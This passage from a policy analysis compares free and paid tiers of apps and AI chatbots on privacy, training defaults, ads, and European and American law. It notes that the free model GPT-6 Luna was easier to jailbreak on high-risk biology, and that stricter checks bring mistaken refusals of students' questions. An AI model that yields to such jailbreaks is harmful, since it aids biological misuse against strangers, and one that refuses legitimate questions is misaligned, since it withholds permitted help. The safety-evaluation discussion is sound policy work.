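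Developers usually removed ad suppliers from the paid version of an app but tended to keep services that had other uses. Criteo, an advertising company, received traffic from only the free version in 195 pairs and from both versions in 4. Crashlytics, which helps developers find out why an app has crashed, received traffic from both versions in 346 pairs and from only the free one in 60. Facebook and the game engine Unity also usually remained. One paid game with more than a million installs was sold as ad-free but sent several advertising companies the same tracking data as its free version.

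The measurements probably miss some sharing. Random taps reach only about 61% of the screens that a person would, so an app that appeared to send nothing may send data from screens the taps never reached. The results are also from 2019, before Google required apps to publish a summary of the data they collect.

Han and colleagues then surveyed 998 Americans, showing them a free app they might install, such as Instagram, and an imaginary ad-free version for 99 cents. About 39% preferred the paid version. In response to an open question, only 28.7% said the two versions would treat personal data differently. But when asked to compare specific practices, participants expected the paid version to share less data with advertisers, keep it for less time and store it more securely. Many people may buy an ad-free app without thinking about privacy, but assume it offers more privacy when someone asks.

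*Can You Pay for Privacy?* (Bamberger et al., 2020) discusses the legal consequences and argues that people who pay to protect their privacy often don't get what they paid for. It also argues that consumers have no obvious cues for telling which paid apps offer better privacy. The article uses the same app pairs as the first study and shares several of its researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's numbers.

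*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) seems to contradict this. It found that free apps reported collecting, on average, three more categories of data than paid apps. But it compared all free apps with all paid ones, and free apps include social networks and shops, which collect a great deal of data and rarely have a paid version. It also relied on developers' own reports, and found some apps whose "Data Not Collected" label contradicted their privacy policy. The matched pairs are more useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade a particular app.

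ChatGPT Plus resembles many of these paid apps. It removes the ads but keeps the free tier's training default and human review. A subscriber who no longer sees ads could easily assume OpenAI has also stopped using their conversations.

### Three reasons for withholding a protection

Some protections cost money to provide. Twitter paid for every text message, so its charge reflected a real cost, even if it handled the change badly. The closest match among AI services is the choice of model, because subscribers' models cost much more to run than the free one and OpenAI couldn't extend them to everyone just by changing a policy. Human review of crisis alerts also costs more as the number of users grows, yet OpenAI provides it on the free tier.

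Companies can also withhold a protection they could provide cheaply, to give customers a reason to upgrade. Microsoft's logs look like an example, because the company decided to include them in standard plans soon after the intrusion became public. AT&T's fee was similar, since AT&T later offered the lower price without the tracking. Outsiders rarely see a company's accounts, but a quick reversal is some evidence that a protection was cheap to provide. It isn't proof, because a company may accept a real cost to end bad publicity.

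OpenAI's Compliance Platform is the AI feature most like Microsoft's logs. It could help an Enterprise or Edu customer's security software spot a thief using an employee's account, but a ten-person firm on ChatGPT Business doesn't get it. OpenAI must spend something to support it, and small firms may have nothing to connect it to, but both were also true of Microsoft's logs.

Advertising in ChatGPT is closer to AT&T's case. A Go subscriber who moves to Plus to avoid ads pays $144 more a year, far more than OpenAI has been earning per user from ads, although the subscriber also gets a better model. Unlike AT&T, OpenAI also lets free users avoid ads by accepting a more limited service. Meta has offered Europeans a more direct choice between paying and accepting tracking.

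A missing protection can also harm people other than the customer. The 21 other organisations in the Microsoft case benefited from a log that the State Department had bought, and a stolen Twitter account can be used to cheat its owner's followers. Charging makes less sense in such cases, because customers deciding whether to buy a protection ignore most of its benefit to other people. AI companies mostly seem to accept this. For example, OpenAI applies its teenage safeguards to both free and paid personal accounts, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells consumers a way around the rules on weapons.

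ChatGPT's free tier is the weak point because its model, GPT-6 Luna, was easier to jailbreak on high-risk biology than GPT-6 Sol. If the classifiers around the model miss an attack, anyone could be harmed. OpenAI has a good financial reason to give free users a cheaper model, but that doesn't justify weaker protection against biological misuse.

Zoom raised the opposite problem, because privacy can hide harm to other people. Zero data retention creates the same problem for AI providers. OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with it by vetting organisations and, later, by letting those customers store the monitoring records themselves. Zoom's experience suggests that a provider could offer some individuals more privacy if they verified their identity, instead of accepting only an organisation's contract as evidence of good faith.

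### Where the comparison with AI fails

Zoom could offer end-to-end encryption because its servers only had to deliver a call. A language model has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it. Sealed hardware can keep the provider's staff from reading the prompt, but running a model that way is much harder than relaying encrypted video.

AT&T's customers had to pay $348 a year to avoid tracking, while ChatGPT and Claude users can opt out of training for free. In this respect, AI companies treat their poorest users better than AT&T did, but only users who find the setting benefit.

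The largest difference is that AI companies can use conversations to improve their products. AT&T didn't need people's browsing history to make its broadband faster, so it could stop all tracking without making the service worse. If every ChatGPT user opted out of training, OpenAI would lose material that might help it build better models, including for the people who opted out. One person's conversations make almost no difference to a model, so each user can opt out and still get nearly all the benefit. This gives AI companies a stronger argument for collecting data by default than AT&T or Avast had, though Anthropic's earlier opt-in policy showed that the argument isn't decisive.

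Training also makes mistakes harder to undo. When AT&T ended its programme, the tracking stopped and customers lost nothing. The FTC ordered Avast to delete the browsing data it had passed to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it, which disrupted little because Jumpshot had closed years earlier. A similar order against OpenAI could require it to withdraw a model that hundreds of millions of people were using, including many whose conversations OpenAI had never trained on. A regulator would have to be very sure before doing that, so users have more reason to care about the default setting before training begins.

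## Should better protection be for sale, and does the law allow it?

European and American law both let AI companies offer different terms on different tiers. European law makes it harder to charge people for avoiding tracking, while American law mostly requires companies to keep their promises and describe their terms honestly. Neither gives individuals a right to the terms that businesses get.

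### When a company needs consent in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. It lists six grounds, and AI companies mostly rely on consent or legitimate interest for advertising and training.

Consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must actively agree, and be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A single "Accept" button for both training and personalised ads would probably fail, because people must be free to agree to one purpose and refuse the other.

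Legitimate interest doesn't require the person to agree. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of Europe's national privacy regulators, adopted its final guidance on this ground on 10 November 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026) set three conditions:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
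2. The company needs the data, because no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well.
3. The person's interests and rights don't outweigh the company's interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on legitimate interest to train on Europeans' chats. Improving a model is a lawful interest, but Anthropic's earlier opt-in policy makes it harder for either company to show that it needs everyone's chats by default. Anthropic could reply that it changed the policy because opt-in worked less well.

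The balance between the two sides also depends on what people reasonably expect. More than half of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that companies could train on their conversations. This weakens the companies' case, although the free opt-out helps it.

Regulators and courts have not settled when AI companies may train on personal data. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest could in principle justify training an AI model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but the ruling was preliminary, and training on public posts is easier to justify than training on private chats. Italy's regulator, however, fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for using data without an adequate legal ground, as Constantin notes. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

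### Paying to avoid tracking

In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that people must be able to keep using a service even if they refuse data uses it doesn't need. The company could offer people who refuse an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

Meta soon relied on those words. From November 2023, Europeans could either agree to tracking for ads on Facebook and Instagram or pay €9.99 a month on the web (€12.99 on a phone) for a version without ads. Regulators call this arrangement "consent or pay".

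The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) didn't rule out fees, but it concluded that large platforms usually can't get valid consent if users' only choices are to accept behavioural advertising or pay. It advised platforms to consider a free third option, such as ads that use little or no personal data, and warned against turning data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off".

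The board also said that a company can't defend its own terms by pointing to a rival that doesn't track people, so the absence of ads in Claude wouldn't mean that a ChatGPT user's consent was freely given. It urged particular caution with services that attracted a large audience while they were free for everyone, because many users may have come to rely on them and be unable to pay. That would matter for ChatGPT, which ran for more than three years before it showed any ads.

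In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to a few very large companies called gatekeepers. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), gatekeepers need people's consent to combine their personal data between services, and must give those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version of the service. Meta had not offered one. The decision covered the period up to November 2024 and gave Meta 60 days to comply, according to IRIS's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*.

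Meta had already changed its design in November 2024, when it cut the subscription price and added a free version with less personalised ads. However, people first had to choose between ads and paying, and a screen then told them they were "all set". Only those who continued saw the less personalised option, which interrupted their browsing with ad breaks.

The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta would offer users a real choice from January 2026. The Commission promised to gather evidence on how many people used it and what effect it had.

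BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, tested the January version. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), it acknowledges that Meta removed the "all set" screen, but objects that the less personalised option still came second and still had ad breaks. Meta also appeared to carry over the setting from the previous design, so people who had never reached the second choice would start with personalised ads. BEUC is a campaign group, but its objection to the ad breaks is convincing, because having less data about someone doesn't force a company to interrupt them.

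Britain's regulator has been more relaxed. In September 2025 it welcomed a Meta subscription that started at £2.99 a month, though Meta offered no free, less personalised alternative.

### How far this reaches AI assistants

OpenAI's European ads are closer to the EDPB's advice than Meta's original offer was. Users who refuse personalisation keep the same free service and see ads based on the current conversation. OpenAI would be in a weaker position if Plus were the only alternative, because Plus also has a better model. The EDPB warns that extra features in the paid version can make the two versions less equivalent, and so make the choice less genuine.

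The board's opinion covers only behavioural advertising, which is based on watching what someone does over time. An ad that follows a single question about mattresses doesn't fit that description, but one based on a three-month conversation might, even though OpenAI counts the whole thread as current. If it does, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on legitimate interest.

The DMA decision doesn't bind OpenAI, but the Act's list of services includes virtual assistants, so the Commission could in principle name an AI assistant as subject to its rules. The Act already matters for companies that are gatekeepers in other markets. Meta, for example, would probably need consent to use Europeans' chats with its assistant to target ads on Facebook, which may be why it left the EU out when it began doing this in December 2025.

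None of these rulings stops OpenAI or Anthropic from training on chats by default. The companies don't ask for consent, and people can opt out without paying, so regulators have no fee to assess.

Consumer law could affect how companies describe their free tiers. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a company misleads people by advertising a service as free when it profits from their data. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues that it does. If the EU court agrees, OpenAI might have to explain what it does with conversations wherever it advertises ChatGPT Free.

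### Europe's proposed rule for AI training

The EU may write the legal ground for training into the GDPR. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments.

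A new article in the member states' text would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or run AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, writes that many companies already do this and that the change would settle a legal dispute. He expects Parliament's position in February 2027, after which the two sides still have to negotiate. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, writes that the text would also allow some training on sensitive data, with new safeguards.

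Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded the Austrian campaign group noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights, including those of people who have never used an AI product. It also argues that the safeguards repeat existing duties.

The disagreement is over whether, under the new article, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights in each case. If so, the article changes less than noyb claims. Otherwise, Europeans would lose one of their main legal arguments against companies training on data from personal accounts by default, whether free or paid.

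### California's rule on charging for privacy

The California Consumer Privacy Act restricts pay-for-privacy by barring companies from refusing service, charging more or providing a worse service because someone has used a right under the Act, such as the right to delete their data or stop its sale.

The Act makes an exception if the difference in price or quality is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the business. A company can also pay people for their data, or offer them a discount, if they opt in and can leave at any time. It must give a good-faith estimate of what the data are worth and explain how it reached the figure. The incentive can't be unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious.

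OpenAI would struggle to defend charging Californians $144 a year, the difference between Go and Plus, to use one of these rights. In August 2026 its ads were bringing in less than $1 per user per year worldwide. Americans are probably worth much more to advertisers than the average user, but even $20 a year each would be far less than $144.

The rule affects chatbots much less than this suggests, because it protects only the rights in the Act. Californians can stop a company from selling their data or sharing it for ads based on their activity across different companies' services, but they have no general right to stop it from training its own models on their chats. The right to limit the use of sensitive information might cover some health conversations, but only if the company collects the information to draw conclusions about the person.

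Regulations that took effect in January 2026 make companies assess the risks of some data uses, but don't add a right for people to opt out of having their data used to train a general chatbot. In California, OpenAI therefore offers ChatGPT's free opt-out largely by choice, and the Act might not stop it from charging for the opt-out.

### Quiet changes of terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that loosening their privacy terms, for example to allow AI training, might be illegal if they told people only through a quiet, retroactive edit. The warning was a blog post with no legal force, and the FTC's leadership has changed since. But the agency had already applied the same principle in 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to rent out customers'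 data, then rented it out and rewrote its policy to cover data it already held.

Anthropic's 2025 change mostly avoided this problem by showing users a pop-up and applying the new terms only to new or resumed chats. Resumed chats are the difficult case, because reopening an old conversation could make messages written under a stricter policy available for training. The preset switch raises the separate question of whether the design was misleading, which the FTC can also treat as deceptive.

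The FTC's approach doesn't require companies to give free and paying users equal terms. If a company openly gives free users worse privacy from the start, the FTC would have little to object to unless the practice itself was unfair.

### Why hospitals and schools buy business tiers

American health and education laws push organisations towards business tiers because they regulate institutions. HIPAA requires a contract that AI companies don't offer with ordinary personal accounts, so organisations covered by the law can't use those accounts for patients' records. Under the education privacy law FERPA, a school can share student records with a supplier without parents' consent if the school directly controls how the supplier uses them, but it can't control records that a teacher pastes into a personal account.

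The FTC has gone further for children under 13. Since April 2026, companies have generally needed separate parental consent under a revised rule before giving a child's data to another company for AI training. The rule has little direct effect on ChatGPT, which doesn't allow children that young, but it is an example of an opt-in requirement in American law.

Some states also protect health information outside hospitals. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to use health data for anything beyond providing the service a person requested. Training on a conversation about an illness plausibly falls under that rule, whether or not the person pays, although companies might argue that improving a chatbot is part of the service. Such laws could give individuals some of the protection that HIPAA gives patients.

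### The case for different terms

OpenAI argues mainly that ads pay for free access and so leave free users better off than they would be with less service or none.

This is a good argument for ads, but it justifies using past chats to choose them only if personalised ads earn much more than ads based on the current conversation. OpenAI should be able to measure the difference in Europe by comparing users who accept personalisation with those who refuse. If it published the result, regulators could judge how much free access personalisation pays for.

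The argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI trains by default on the chats of subscribers, who already pay. OpenAI could reply that subscribers pay for computing, while training improves the models that everyone uses. That may be true, but it would also be a reason to collect data from all customers, including businesses.

Critics of European enforcement worry about its economic cost. *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* objects that the Commission has said it is willing to ignore the losses it causes large platforms. A platform that loses revenue may cut its free service, so ignoring these losses could harm the people the Commission wants to help. But users don't necessarily bear the whole loss, because much of it may come out of profits.

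Another argument for different terms is that business customers have legal duties of their own. Providers rarely make this argument outright, but OpenAI's contracts for hospitals reflect it. Such contracts cost money, as do the audits and security reviews that come with them, and extending them to everyone who uses AI for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe, would be wasteful.

The weakness of this argument is that the hospital's duty exists to protect the patient, and a diagnosis is just as sensitive when the patient types it into a personal account. The best reply is that patients choose to use ChatGPT but have no say in which software their hospital buys. That justifies stricter rules for hospitals, but it is a poor reason to let contractors read patients' chats by default, and changing that default would need no extra paperwork.

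The third argument is that adults should be free to exchange data for a service. A ban on such exchanges would hurt someone who values a chatbot highly and doesn't mind if a stranger reads their recipes. California's legislature accepted a version of this argument when it allowed companies to pay for personal information.

The EDPB rejects the idea that personal data are a tradeable commodity. But EU law is not fully consistent on this, because a 2019 directive gives people contractual remedies when they provide data instead of money for a digital service. Lawmakers evidently recognised that such exchanges happen, though they didn't want to endorse them.

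The argument for free exchange is strongest when people know what they are giving up, own what they give and can change their minds. Training on chats often meets none of these conditions. Its defenders can reply that companies should explain the terms better, but that doesn't help other people whose information is in the conversation.

### The case against

King et al. and Christakis both argue that obscure defaults weaken users' agreement. If most people never change a setting, and many don't know it exists, a company learns very little about what they want from their leaving it on. BEUC makes the same criticism of Meta.

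The companies' best reply is that training on chats by default can be fair even if users never deliberately chose it. They can argue that each person's chats add a tiny amount to a model and carry a small risk, that everyone benefits from the improvements, and that anyone who disagrees can opt out for free. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the risk, which outsiders can't estimate well.

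The EDPB and Schrems hold that privacy is a fundamental right that shouldn't depend on income. Others can reply that nobody has a right to a free chatbot, and that people often give up a right in exchange for something, as when they sign a confidentiality agreement.

The objection that privacy shouldn't be a luxury applies to less of AI than its supporters might expect, because opting out of training is already free. The protections that would matter most to someone with a serious secret, such as zero data retention, generally aren't sold to individuals. A journalist protecting a source might gladly pay for them. Someone who thinks privacy shouldn't be a luxury has reason to object to selling these protections too, but letting individuals buy them would still help some people.

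Conversations also reveal information about people who never agreed to share it. noyb raises this objection to the proposed European rule, and it applies to a chat about a sister's divorce as much as to old social media posts. The user's right to make a bargain with OpenAI doesn't extend to the sister's information. People have always discussed one another in letters and emails that other companies carry and store, but an email provider doesn't usually need to learn from a message to deliver it.

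If a free model's safety protections fail and it helps someone attack a hospital, the patients are harmed whether or not they use AI. As with Microsoft's security logs, customers have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers, so providers can't rely on demand when deciding how much to supply.

A provider can argue that free models need fewer safeguards because they are often less capable. OpenAI's own tests support this much better for hacking than for biology.

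### Proposals for a common floor

A common floor would set a minimum for every tier and let companies compete above it.

| Proposal | Main cost | Who might still lack protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training only by opt-in | Fewer and less varied conversations to learn from | People mentioned in someone else's chat |
| The same minimum safety on every tier | More computing or more mistaken refusals on the free tier | People using other companies' apps, unless the rule covers the API |
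| A clear comparison at sign-up | Some people may decide not to sign up | People who don't read it or don't have an account |
| Designs that stop staff from reading chats | Harder investigations and fewer chances to help people in danger | People whose devices or providers don't support them |

King and colleagues recommend that companies train on users' conversations only if the users opt in. Companies might lose less data than one would expect. If only 5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users agreed, OpenAI would still have conversations from 60 million people.

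More importantly, those people wouldn't be typical. If few Swahili speakers opted in, for example, OpenAI would learn less about how its models fail in Swahili. It could pay some people to share their conversations, which would cost more but make the exchange explicit. The rule would also have to cover how companies ask, since a company could technically ask everyone by showing a pop-up with the switch already on, and very little would change.

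Christakis suggests some improvements that would require less of providers. They could let people keep their history without allowing training, as ChatGPT already does, and stop treating a thumbs-down as permission to use a whole conversation after someone has opted out. Providers would lose little useful data, and it is hard to see a good argument against the second change.

Tiers can be equally safe while using different models. A regulator could require each tier to pass the same tests, run on the whole product, including its classifiers, because that is what an attacker faces. If the minimum were blocking 80% of jailbreaks on high-risk biology, GPT-6 Sol would pass without its classifiers, and GPT-6 Luna would need classifiers or more training. Stricter checks would probably block some legitimate questions from students, so the tests should also measure mistaken refusals.

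The same minimum should apply to features such as crisis support and safeguards for teenagers in apps the provider runs. A small developer using the API may not be able to build these features, and requiring the provider to supply them would raise prices for everyone. Vetted security workers could still get fewer refusals, because the minimum would apply to what an unvetted person can get by opening an account.

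Disclosure would be the cheapest proposal. A provider could show what changes between tiers before someone signs up or upgrades. For ChatGPT, the most useful line might be "Plus removes ads, but we may still train on your chats unless you opt out." People often assume that an ad-free app is more private, and this would correct that mistake just before they pay.

Christakis also wants a standard notice that humans may review chats, and clearer information about which suppliers can read them. But disclosure is hardest on people with the least time or confidence to read legal terms, and it doesn't help people who are mentioned in someone else's chat. Companies that sell different terms should at least have to disclose them, but disclosure is a weak substitute for better defaults.

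Designs such as Apple's and Meta's, in which servers don't keep a request after answering it, would protect best against curious staff, leaks and quiet policy changes. For a chatbot with history and memory, the provider would also need to store encrypted conversations that only the user could unlock. A user who lost the key might lose years of chats.

The hard part is deciding when staff may read a conversation, as it is with Sealed Mode, Christakis's proposal for sensitive chats. As a compromise, a provider could seal conversations by default and let users share one when they report a problem or appeal a ban. That wouldn't help if the user was planning to hurt someone else, so the provider would have to either make an exception for serious threats or accept that it will miss some.

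Someone also has to verify that the seal works. Christakis lists options for this, from a company's own declaration to certification under the GDPR. An independent audit would be worth its cost, because users can't inspect the servers and a false promise of secrecy could lead them to disclose more than they otherwise would. Large providers could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of accounts. A small provider might need a shared standard or a cloud company's certified system to offer the same protection.
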